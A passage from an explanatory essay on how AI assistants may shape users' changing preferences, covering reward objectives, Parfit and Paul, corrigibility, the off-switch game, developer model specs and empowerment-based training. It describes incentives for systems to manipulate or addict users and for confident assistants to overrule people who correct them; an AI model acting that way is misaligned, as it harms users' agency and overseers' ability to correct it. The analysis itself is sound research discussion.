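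In a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, both objectives can lead a robot to obstruct the human it is helping. The two make soup for points, and the human earns a small bonus for tasks they enjoy. At first they enjoy only delivering soup on plates, but each onion they put in a pot moves their taste halfway towards onions. Every soup needs three onions and one plate, so a human who prefers onions earns more bonuses. Under real-time reward, the robot has a reason to block the plates until the human comes to prefer onions. If the score is based on the human's original taste, the robot has a reason to block the onions, even when the human could help the team by dropping one in a pot on the way past.

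Using the original preferences also doesn't guarantee that the system leaves the person unchanged. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. Judged by his original ambition, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would score each step at −10 once he was a poet. The same would be true if he scored each step at −1,000, because the objective doesn't include how Derek feels later.

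### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of combining a person's changing evaluations. Two more of their cases help distinguish these methods. In one, clickbait immediately pleases a reader but leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. In the other, Diana is slumped on the couch scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge energises her, and when energised she scores being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100.

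| Objective | What it optimises | A case on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of each step's score, by the person's state at that step | It converts Bob once H exceeds 2. |
| Final reward | The score of the whole history, by the person's last state | It converts Bob even when H is 1. |
| Initial reward | The score of the whole history, by the person's first state | It keeps an already converted Bob converted, and pushes Derek into poetry. |
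| Natural shifts reward | Each step's score, by the states the person would have passed through without the AI | Left alone, Derek would keep his ambition, so it still pushes him into poetry. |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's evaluative states to develop as they would have without the AI | It can never nudge Diana, and it would forbid much of what tutors and therapists do. |
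| Myopic reward | The score of the next step only | It serves clickbait. |
| Privileged reward | The score of the whole history, by one state that the designer considers correct | Someone has to pick the state, and picking Derek's ambition makes him miserable. |
| ParetoUD | Among policies that every reachable state scores at least as high as inaction, one that no other such policy beats | It leaves Diana on the couch, because tired Diana objects to every nudge. |

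Final reward produces the strangest result in Derek's case. The best policy under this objective pushes him through a life of poetry that he hates, then lets him lapse at the last step so that his old ambition returns and he approves of that life.

Carroll and colleagues treat their models of Bob and Diana as mathematically the same, with only the story attached to the numbers differing. Many people will feel that the AI should leave Bob alone, and at least some will feel that it should get Diana moving. If both feelings are right, no formula based only on scores and transition probabilities can be right in both cases. A designer can choose one objective for a fitness app and another for a news feed, but this is harder for a general-purpose assistant, which may handle diets, politics and career changes in the same week.

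ParetoUD comes closest to a workable compromise. It permits influence if every version of the person would rather have the system than not. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But every version of Taylor ranks staying undecided last, so the AI may recommend either career.

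The rule gives a veto to every state the AI could bring about, even those it never does. Suppose it could also persuade Taylor to be perfectly content with indecision. In that state Taylor would rank inaction first, so the mere possibility would stop the AI from recommending either career. A more persuasive system can bring about more states and so faces more vetoes. The systems most able to help would therefore be the most restricted, unless somebody decided that certain states shouldn't count, which is the kind of judgement the rule was meant to avoid.

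Carroll and colleagues also match existing training methods to these objectives. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement resemble real-time reward, because users click according to their tastes at the time. Training a language model on human comparisons of its answers resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may have flattered or impressed them. If each whole answer counts as one step, the same training looks myopic. These matches depend on strong simplifying assumptions, such as that the system's observations reveal the evaluator's state. Also, the people who rate answers are often not the people who later use the model. The matches are therefore more useful as a guide to which kinds of influence to look for than as evidence about any particular product.

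### What a shorter horizon fixes

Ruth's assistant kept her reading varied when its horizon was one Saturday, and a system maximizing real-time reward did not convert Bob when its horizon was one step. Designers might therefore make systems short-sighted on purpose, which helps in two ways. Training that covers only five conversations can't produce an influence that takes twenty, and an influence that lowers reward at first may not have time to make up the loss.

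The second effect explains why long horizons are dangerous. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about models with two evaluative states, no randomness and no way back from the influenced state. If the long-run average real-time reward per step is higher after influence than under the best policy without it, then every optimal policy influences the person when the horizon is long enough. This happens because the loss from changing someone occurs once, while the gain recurs. If the change loses 1,000 points and then adds half a point per step, the gains offset the loss after 2,000 steps. Someone who consults an assistant twenty times a day would reach that point in 100 days.

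A short horizon also leaves out delayed harms. A system that optimizes only for the next click will favor clickbait, whereas a longer horizon would include the resulting loss of trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, and Carroll and colleagues report that the test succeeded. But a system with a horizon long enough to account for the harm of clickbait might also learn how to make users addicted.

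The same kind of influence can even switch from worse than inaction to better and back as the number of steps grows. In one of the paper's models, doing nothing yields a reward of 1 per step. The first two acts of influence yield -10 each, the third yields 9, the fourth 8, and so on, eventually falling below zero. Over five steps, influence totals 4 and inaction 5. Over six, influence is better, by 10 to 6, and it remains better up to 15 steps, where the totals are 19 and 15. At 16 steps it is worse again, by 15 to 16. A developer who tested this system only at five and 16 steps would miss the incentive to influence people at the lengths in between.

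It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively optimizing. In 2016, YouTube's recommender predicted, for each candidate video, how long the user's whole session would last, and chose the video with the highest prediction. This choice was myopic in form, but the predictions came from sessions that earlier recommendations had shaped. If engineers retrain the predictor on the new sessions, deploy it and repeat, each round improves on the last, and with accurate enough predictions the process converges on what a long-horizon planner would do. Real platforms have noisy predictions, changing audiences and extra filters, so it is unclear how closely they follow this pattern.

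### Parfit and Paul on changing selves

Derek's story adapts one from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Parfit's version, he supposes that as a young man he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later. He no longer wants it. Parfit asks whether he now has any reason to write poems, and most people would say no. But if past desires carry no weight, it is hard to see why Alice's assistant should honour her request for even one day after she regrets it.

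The same book contains a case closer to Alice's. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her, and in middle age he does beg her. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel that she owed her loyalty to the young man she had promised. Alice's assistant is in a similar position, because Alice's first request was to disregard what she would say later.

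L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that a person can't evaluate beforehand. Someone who has never had a child, Paul argues, cannot know what having one will be like for her, and the experience may also change what she cares about. She therefore can't decide in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and choosing the best one. An AI system with data on a million parents might predict quite accurately how satisfied she would be. But it would be predicting the satisfaction of the person she would become, and she could reasonably ask why that person's judgment should decide the choice.

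Some of the paper's objectives have counterparts in this literature. Carroll and colleagues compare initial reward to Parfit's "present-aim theory", on which people should act on the aims they have now. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgement afterwards. This test is close to final reward and has the same weakness, because a successful manipulator passes it. Richard Pettigrew replied in 2022 that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it, and ParetoUD extends his condition to long sequences of nudges. Pettigrew had earlier suggested that a person making a choice should take a weighted average of what their different selves value. Somebody has to set the weights, and weights that change at each decision can lead the person to keep abandoning their plans.

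Unlike in most of these philosophical cases, an AI assistant may have helped create the preference it must now decide whether to serve, and its training may have rewarded it for that influence. The Russian's wife did not make him conservative, and she gains nothing from his conversion.

### Asking how the change came about

One response to the cases of Bob and Diana is to give the system the information that their models leave out. People who object to Bob's conversion usually object to how it happened, but a dynamic-reward MDP records only that he changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applies this approach to shifts in moral judgements, separating legitimate changes, which an AI should ideally follow, from illegitimate ones, which its developers might want to ignore. If someone's later answers reflect better-formed views, the system should follow them. If the person considered all the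 information when giving the earlier answers but not the later ones, there is a case for keeping the earlier answers. Technical fixes, such as training methods that tolerate noisy feedback, also depend on knowing which kind of change occurred.

This helps most when the two kinds of change look different from outside, but often they won't. Alice may order fast food because she has reconsidered what makes life worth living, or because she had a bad day. Her message to her assistant could be identical in both cases.

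*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on dynamic-reward models and divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The distinction is useful for Alice, whose desire for fast food may be a passing want that conflicts with a longer commitment to her health. It is less useful for Derek, whose ambition is part of his identity but would make him miserable for years. An assistant that always sided with the deeper layer would push him into poetry. Bob's conversion may have changed the deeper layers themselves.

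Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that bears on how anyone could obtain R_θ. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function in a given state as whatever the best available learning method would infer from the person in that state. But psychologists have found that people express different preferences depending on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. So asking Ruth to choose between two books might create the preference that the assistant then records, and the fixed marks that the model assigns to the curious Ruth may partly result from such questions.

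Kanwal and Tran propose treating alignment as controlling how AI influences the way people's preferences change over time. They want those preferences to develop in ways that are coherent and grounded in evidence, that people endorse on reflection, and that leave people protected from manipulation and better able to act. These aims are attractive, but they can conflict. Diana might endorse the nudges on reflection and still find the trainer manipulative. A designer would have to rank the aims, and would then face the same choice that Carroll and colleagues describe. Others also defend deferring to what people endorse on reflection, and regard it as part of what alignment already means.

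*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from individuals to populations. It examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the structure of social networks and differences between people. It describes rewarding actions that go against users' true preferences as a failure of alignment. Carroll and colleagues, however, doubt that a person has a single true reward function. Even if one existed, they expect that developers couldn't find it, since nobody knows how to remove every bias from people's feedback or put people in a position to give perfect feedback.

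### Acceptable help without an optimum

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are so cautious that they often allow only inaction. They suggest, but don't claim to prove, that there may be no straightforward solution. Their evidence is a set of counterexamples in tiny models where the designer knows every score in advance. These show that none of the eight is safe and useful everywhere, but not how often the failures would occur among real users. A ninth objective might also do better if it drew on richer information. But if the right policy is unclear even when the designer knows every score, measuring preferences better will not make it clear.

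They remain cautiously optimistic. People help friends and children through changes of heart without a theory of changing selves, usually in ways that others find acceptable. Societies also hold elections, although economists have proved that no voting rule can satisfy every reasonable requirement at once. An assistant might similarly settle for an acceptable compromise. It could remind Alice of her earlier request, ask whether she still wants the fast food, and order it if she says yes. Neither Alice would call this ideal, since the earlier Alice wanted a refusal and the later Alice wanted no lecture, but both could probably accept it.

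The comparison with friends has limits. A friend who talks Alice out of her diet has not been through training that rewarded thousands of slightly different ways of doing so, and other friends may notice and object. A friend also doesn't have the same conversation with millions of people, where a small lean in one direction would add up. Acceptability also depends on whom one asks and when. Bob finds his conversion perfectly acceptable once it has happened, so a developer who surveys users after a year with the product would learn his current view but not his earlier one. Asking the same people before they start, and keeping their answers, would at least show where their earlier and later views differ.

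## The reply that proper alignment already protects agency

Most people want to stay in control of their own lives and not be manipulated, so an assistant that serves what a user wants should respect both wishes. If it narrows the user's life in a way they would hate, it has misread them or ignored part of what they want, and both are ordinary kinds of misalignment. On this view, a well-aligned system learns that agency is one of the many things people value, so agency doesn't need the separate objective that Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew call for.

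If a user would mind losing some of their agency, a system that takes it away is failing to serve them, so it isn't properly aligned. If they wouldn't mind, even after learning all the facts and thinking them over, critics of the reply have to explain whom the loss harms.

### Correction because people want it

Christiano made an influential version of this argument in *Corrigibility* (2017). He called a system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed about its behaviour, helps them make better decisions, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. His definition covers most of what critics fear losing. Other writers often use the word more narrowly, for a system that lets people switch it off.

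His argument concerns a system that acts on a person's short-term preferences, meaning roughly what she would want it to do now. Ruth's preferences go beyond getting a good book. She also wants the assistant to answer her questions honestly and to stop when she tells it to. If she is unhappy, on average, with how open to correction the assistant is, it is by definition mistaken about her preferences. It turns off when she presses the off button because that is what she prefers, without any special mechanism.

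The system wouldn't have to know Ruth very well to guess that she doesn't want lies about a novel, even if it's hard to guess whether she will like it. Christiano described a system that predicts how happy she would say she was with each possible action. If it is considering a message because the message would mislead her, it should be able to predict that she would object. He thought this prediction would be easier than devising the deception, and that more capable systems would be better at it. He mostly limited the claim to situations like those in training, and treated reliability elsewhere as a separate problem.

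Christiano preferred short-term preferences because a system that acts on them would help people correct it. Even a rough picture of what Ruth wants now includes her wish for the system to understand her better, so the system would help her improve that picture. A system could instead adopt what it takes to be her long-term values and accept correction only when doing so serves them. If it had those values slightly wrong, it would have a reason to resist her attempts to fix the mistake, and the two would become adversaries. Developers therefore don't have to get a system's values exactly right. If they get close enough to make it corrigible, it will help them with the rest, including when it designs its successors.

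All of this takes Ruth's preferences as they are when the system acts. It explains how an imperfect system could come to match them, but not what happens if the system's help changes them in the meantime. If Ruth gradually stops caring about control, a system that closely tracks her preferences will stop protecting it as she does.

### Uncertainty as a reason to ask

The computer scientist Stuart Russell relies more on uncertainty. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that a system with one fixed goal won't accept correction, because letting people change the goal would get in the way of achieving it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out unsure what those are and learn about them from human behaviour. Researchers call the resulting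 model an assistance game, in which the person and the machine share one payoff that depends on the person's preferences.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell analysed a small version, the off-switch game, in 2017. Suppose Ruth's assistant is deciding whether to move her savings into a share fund. It estimates a 60% chance that the move would be worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −8. Ruth knows which is true.

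| What the assistant does | Expected value to Ruth |
|---|---|
| Moves the money without asking | (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −8) = 2.8 |
| Leaves the money where it is | 0 |
| Proposes the move and lets her decide | (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6 |

Asking is best because Ruth will block the move if it would hurt her. The assistant also has a reason not to manipulate her. The payoff is what the move is worth to her, whether or not she approved it, so if a slanted description made her approve the move in every case, the expected value would fall back to 2.8.

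This protection depends on her preferences not changing, as they don't in the basic game. Suppose the assistant's description gives her a real taste for risk, so that the fund would be worth 10 to her either way. If the objective counts the preferences she ends up with, describing the fund this way before asking is worth 10, while simply asking is worth 6. The assistant then has an influence incentive, which its uncertainty about her original preferences does not remove.

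The assistant also has less reason to ask as it learns, much as people expect an accountant to ask fewer questions after twenty years. If it becomes 99% sure that the fund suits Ruth, moving the money without asking is worth 9.82 and asking is worth 9.9. If the interruption itself lowered the value to Ruth by 0.1, asking would be a mistake. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. The problem is more worrying if Ruth sometimes gives the wrong answer. At 60% confidence, the assistant should still ask unless she is wrong more than about 35% of the time. At 99%, it should overrule her if she is wrong more than 0.8% of the time. A system that is very confident but mistaken would therefore ignore the person best placed to correct it. Christiano thought his objection to slightly wrong long-term values applied to assistance games too.

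Some researchers would rather build deference in directly. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives a system five separate objectives, ranked in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the ordinary task. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 ICML paper, instead changes the goal, scoring each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the system rejected all updates. Because the score assumes rejection whatever the system does, the system gains nothing by actually rejecting an update. In tests, the method produced corrigible behaviour in small grid worlds and in language models given the new goal through a prompt.

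These proposals make it easier for people to correct a machine, but that is only part of keeping their agency. For example, Ruth could have a perfectly reliable off switch for ten years and never think of a reason to press it.

### Preferences about preferences

A defender of alignment can try to deal with changing preferences by saying which ones count. Serving Ruth properly would mean serving the preferences she would endorse if she were well informed and had thought about them. It would also mean respecting her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made desires about desires central to a theory of the will in 1971. His best-known example is an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire.

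Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin applied the idea to recommender systems in 2022. They argued that nobody can solve preference manipulation without knowing users' meta-preferences, because people want some changes in their tastes and not others. For example, a listener may ask a music service to help her learn to like opera. A system that kept her tastes fixed would fail her, and so would one that let them shift towards whatever is easiest to recommend.

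Meta-preferences also help distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Even when she is tired, Diana may well want to become someone who exercises, while Bob presumably has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist.

Russell had already suggested that machines might learn people's meta-preferences, but he thought the useful ones would be about how preferences change. Someone who wants to want less cake already prefers, in a sense, to eat less of it, and needs help acting on that preference. Asking Ruth which influences she would let shape her tastes may be more informative. She might accept argument and experience but reject flattery. An assistant that knew this could judge a change in her tastes without knowing in advance where it would lead.

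*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors including Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, argues that preferences fail to capture the full content of human values, some of which may not be comparable on a single scale. It proposes instead aligning a system with norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on. A financial assistant would then owe Ruth roughly what a good adviser owes a client, including a duty not to exploit her ignorance, whether or not she had ever formed a preference about it. On this view, proper alignment would protect agency, but serving preferences would not be enough.

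### Ruth hands over her finances

Suppose Ruth inherits £80,000 and asks her AI assistant to run her finances, including her bills and investments, and to bother her as little as possible. The paperwork takes her three hours a week, and she would rather spend the time reading. She understands that in five years she will know less about money than she does now.

Defenders of alignment would say the assistant should agree, because deciding what not to think about is part of running one's own life. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in 1988 that people who choose to live under restrictions, such as the discipline of a monastery, aren't less autonomous for that reason alone. If the assistant refused, or insisted on a weekly lesson about bonds, it would be putting its own idea of a good life ahead of hers. That would be paternalistic, and it wouldn't clearly preserve her agency, since she could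 spend the 150 hours on something she chose.

Those who want a separate agency objective would worry more about her ability to manage money later. A strict version of their rule might forbid the arrangement, while a more moderate one would allow it but keep her involved. The two sides would probably divide roughly as follows:

| Decision | Serving what Ruth wants | Making agency a separate objective |
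|---|---|---|
| Regular bills | Pay them without asking. | Pay them without asking. |
| Investments | Choose within limits she has set, and ask when unsure what she would want. | Offer a few options with reasons, so that she stays able to judge them. |
| Reports, which she doesn't want | Stop sending them, once she knows what she will miss. | Keep sending a short one. |
| Exchanging a pension for an annuity she can't cancel | Explain the consequences and get her explicit decision. | Also recommend a delay, and encourage her to get advice elsewhere. |

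The two sides agree about most of this. John Stuart Mill, who strongly opposed paternalism, denied that people could sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all future freedom. Both sides can similarly treat an arrangement that Ruth can't leave as a special case. But she might be formally able to leave and still be unable to in practice. She may be able to cancel the assistant's access with one click, but if she no longer knows which accounts she has, cancelling will leave her with a mess to sort out. An up-to-date page listing her accounts and regular payments would make leaving much easier, and she wouldn't have to read it until she wanted to.

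Their real disagreement is about the third row. Sending Ruth reports she has knowingly declined is mildly paternalistic, but without them she will have less reason to look at the page.

Ruth might also ask the assistant never to sell her shares in a crash, even if she begs it to. An assistant that acts on her present wishes would sell anyway. According to one reply in the online discussion of *Corrigibility*, binding oneself and delegating to an AI are separate problems, so people who can bind themselves by some other means can delegate what remains to a corrigible system. Ruth could, for example, put the money in a fixed-term account and let the assistant manage the rest. The assistant would then never have to enforce her earlier wishes against her present ones, but this only works for commitments that somebody else is willing to enforce.

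### How developers write autonomy into their rules

Anthropic trains its general-purpose Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from them. Anthropic wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user asks for a bug fix that Claude thinks is unwise, Claude can say so but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. Similarly, when a user wants to do something legal but dangerous, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is the user's.

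The rule on dependence is a version of the appeal to endorsed preferences. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in their interest. By this standard, Claude could run Ruth's finances unless she had mentioned wanting to understand money better.

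Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because a small nudge repeated across many conversations could have a large effect on society. Its warning sign for manipulation is that Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset them if they found out. But Anthropic accepts some dependence, such as relying on a doctor or an encyclopedia without checking everything, as long as people's trust responds to how reliable the source is.

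Autonomy has no fixed rank among the values that Claude should weigh when a request could cause harm. Lawfare, which covers law and security, counted at least fourteen such values, listed in no particular order, and summed up the guidance to Claude as "weigh these, good luck". A fixed order would make Claude's behaviour easier to predict. But it would have to put Ruth's autonomy always above or always below her welfare, and neither order seems right for both a risky investment and a suicidal crisis.

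The constitution also prioritizes human oversight of Claude, but mainly Anthropic's ability to oversee and correct its models through official channels. Anthropic says that oversight by users often matters too. Still, a model could accept every correction from its developer while a user slowly lost track of what it was doing for her. Under Christiano's broad definition, the user's loss of oversight would be a failure of corrigibility.

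OpenAI gives users' autonomy as a reason for models to follow instructions. The October version of its *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a further revision in August 2026 mainly concerned other subjects, such as teenagers' relationships with assistants and responses to false premises.

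OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company does not want its models to independently pursue its goal of benefiting humanity. They should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, within hard safety limits. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be ruling on moral questions for everyone. For example, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first asking the user to justify the business. When a model acts on someone's behalf, OpenAI wants it to favour reversible steps and avoid bad surprises, so it would need to take more care with Ruth's annuity than with her electricity bill.

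A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong post, reports that some people consider OpenAI's approach safer because they worry that a system with long-term goals could decide to subvert human oversight for the greater good. A smaller version of this worry applies to Ruth. An assistant that cares about how her life goes over decades has a much stronger motive to steer her than one that only carries out the day's instructions. But the second assistant will also keep carrying out her instructions as they drift.

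Models don't always follow their written rules. OpenAI tested its models on scenarios covering the whole Spec and found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These averages don't show how well the models respect autonomy in particular. The tests also use a small number of representative examples, so they are unlikely to detect an effect that builds up over years with one user.

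### When the wish for control changes

Suppose Ruth at first wants to approve every payment above £200. The approvals are tedious and the assistant is always right, so each month she agrees to raise the limit by 10%. After two years the limit is about £1,970, and after three it is about £6,180. She freely agreed to each of the 36 increases. If the assistant had asked at the start for permission to spend £6,000 at a time, she would have refused.

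A system of the kind Christiano described would raise the limit every month, because each month Ruth wants it to. His point that manipulation is easy to recognise doesn't help, because nothing the assistant tells her is manipulative. A defender could answer that Ruth would have wanted to know in the first month where this was heading, so an aligned assistant would have told her. That is a good answer for changes the assistant can foresee, but if it warns her only in the third year, she may say that she no longer cares.

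She may have sensibly learned to trust a reliable assistant, or she may have lost a habit worth keeping. Her present preferences can't show which. A meta-preference might show this if she had said at the outset that she was happy to delegate more as the assistant proved reliable, but not just because she had stopped paying attention. The assistant could then check whether she still looked at its record before agreeing to delegate more. But her attachment to that condition can fade in the same way as her wish to approve payments.

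### Losses that nobody reports

If Ruth's unhappiness is the sign that the assistant has got her preferences wrong, a loss she doesn't notice will go undetected. The assistant might always show her the same three funds, when forty would suit her, until she assumes there are no others. She would then have no complaint to make. Whether people usually notice this sort of influence is an empirical question.

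Defenders have a strong answer in principle. Ruth wants real options, not just the feeling of having them. Robert Nozick made a similar point in 1974 with an imaginary machine that could give people any experience they liked. He expected people to refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not merely experience doing them. If he was right, an assistant that took away Ruth's control while preserving her sense of it would fail by her own standards, even if she never found out.

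Building this into a system is harder. Developers learn what people want largely from those people's choices and ratings, which won't include an objection that Ruth never formed. Anthropic's warning sign helps a little, since it depends on how she would react if she found out. But Claude can apply it only to influence that it recognises, and Claude may not recognise that it keeps picking the same three funds.

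### Where reflection starts

What Ruth would want on reflection may depend on the values she starts with. Reflection seems to solve both problems, because a well-informed Ruth would know about the forty funds and the whole three-year history of the spending limit. But she would still have to judge those facts by some set of values. The heir raised in a rich sect could reflect for years and still endorse its doctrine, because he would judge every argument by it. Ruth could be consistent and well informed both in the first month, when she might conclude that adults should keep an eye on their own money, and in the third year, when she might conclude that doing so is a waste of a life.

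Aligning the assistant with the earlier Ruth risks locking its reward to her old values, while aligning it with the later Ruth rewards it for whatever changed her. Ruth could reflect with the assistant's help, but the assistant would then decide which considerations to raise and in what order, which could also influence her.

Whichever Ruth does the reflecting, she will almost certainly object to lies and hidden fees, and she will probably want some way to take her finances back. So the reply works well against the most flagrant ways of taking control from her. It is much weaker on how much financial competence she ought to keep, because the two Ruths disagree about that. The role norms that Zhi-Xuan and co-authors favour would apply to both Ruths, so there would be no need to choose which one to start from. But other people would have a say in writing those norms, and might forbid an arrangement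 that Ruth understood perfectly well and still wanted.

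## The proposal to make human power the objective

An assistant that tried to increase what Ruth is able to do, whatever she wants, would not have to decide which Ruth to serve. It would need to know how the world works and roughly how people pursue goals, but would not need to guess hers. It would also have one less motive for changing her. In the model of her Saturdays, the assistant gained half a point by settling her taste. An assistant scored on her power would gain nothing that way, because her marks don't enter the score.

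### Measuring what a person can do

The proposal needs a measure of power. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the later state of its world. Channel capacity is the largest amount of information that a channel can carry, in bits. Here the actions are the message that goes in, and the later state is the message that comes out:

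Empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of H(later state) − H(later state, given the actions)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With k equally likely possibilities, the entropy is log₂ k bits. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the later state when they don't know what the person did, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they find out. The difference measures how much the person's actions determine the later state.

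Suppose Ruth can order any of eight books and always receives the one she ordered. An observer who hasn't seen her order has 3 bits of uncertainty about which book will arrive, and seeing the order removes all of it, so her empowerment is 3 bits. If the shop sends the same detective novel whatever she orders, her empowerment is 0, even if she would have chosen that novel.

| What the shop does | Uncertainty before seeing her order | Uncertainty after seeing it | Empowerment |
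|---|---|---|---|
| Offers eight books and always sends the right one | 3 bits | 0 | 3 bits |
| Sends one fixed book, whatever she orders | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers two books and sends the wrong one 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Offers two books and sends the wrong one 1% of the time | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

In the third row, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% raises Ruth's empowerment by almost three quarters without adding any titles. By this measure, an assistant can give people power just by making their existing tools more reliable.

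### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Programmers who use AI assistants often accept a large block of suggested code and then have to repair the part the assistant guessed wrong. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by training an assistant on effective empowerment, a version of empowerment based on how the person actually chooses actions rather than the best possible way of choosing them. A programmer typing predictable code has little effective empowerment at that moment, so the assistant should write that code and return control to the programmer where the program could go several ways.

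The method, called Empower, needs no human ratings. It starts from a finished program and cuts it at a random point. A language model that hasn't seen the programming problem estimates the probability of each piece of text after the cut. The training example runs for as long as the combined probability of these pieces stays above a threshold, and the assistant learns to write that stretch and stop. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next five pieces have probabilities of 99%, 98%, 95%, 90% and 50%. The first four multiply to about 83%, and the fifth would bring the product down to 41%, so the assistant learns to write four pieces and leave the fifth to the programmer.

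The unpredictability of a piece of text is a rough stand-in for empowerment, because it sets only an upper limit on how much influence a person has by writing it. The wording of a comment in a program, for example, is hard to predict but doesn't affect how the program runs. An assistant that relies on this measure therefore leaves people to write the unpredictable parts, which are not always the important ones.

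Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on 4,138 competition problems, each with one attempted solution by a language model. They tested the assistants on 554 other problems, with the programmer simulated by a second language model that accepted or rejected each suggestion and added a little code. The table compares the share of problems solved with Empower and with the best of the other methods, which included untrained assistants and assistants trained to write a fixed or random amount.

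| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Solved with Empower | Solved with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six pairings, though its lead in the fifth was about one standard error. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained to write a fixed amount, but only one pairing shows a gain that large. Against the assistant trained to write 20 tokens (words or parts of words), the average gain over all six pairings is about 107%.

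In one pairing, the simulated programmer accepted 54% of the suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens and 32% of Empower's. But it solved 16% of the problems with the untrained assistant and 28% with Empower. A developer who chose between them by acceptance rate would have picked the assistant that helped the programmer less.

The human study had 18 participants. Each spent 25 minutes on a Python problem alone, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, Empower and an untrained model limited to 20 tokens. The order was random, and participants did not know which assistant was which. Fourteen said they would rather use Empower. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 against 12.9). Eleven found Empower's suggestions more relevant,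 which could easily be chance.

Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were roughly half as long. Participants may simply have liked being interrupted less. The version they used also kept writing until the combined probability fell to about 6%, a much lower threshold than in the simulations. The study gives some reason to think programmers enjoy an assistant that leaves decisions to them, but fifteen minutes is too short to find out whether they would keep skills that another assistant would have eroded.

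### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, object that channel capacity leaves out goals. They treat a goal as any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. For each possible goal, the AI system, which they call a robot, estimates the probability p that the person would reach it if she pursued it. Her power is then:

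Power = log₂ (p₁^ζ + p₂^ζ + p₃^ζ + …)

The designer sets ζ (zeta) above 1 so that goals a person can reliably achieve count for more, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. Suppose Ruth can choose between two books, each certain to arrive. Her power is log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. Now suppose she chooses between two mystery parcels, each equally likely to contain either of two titles, and all four titles are different. She can try for any title but has only a 50% chance of getting it, so her power is log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases.

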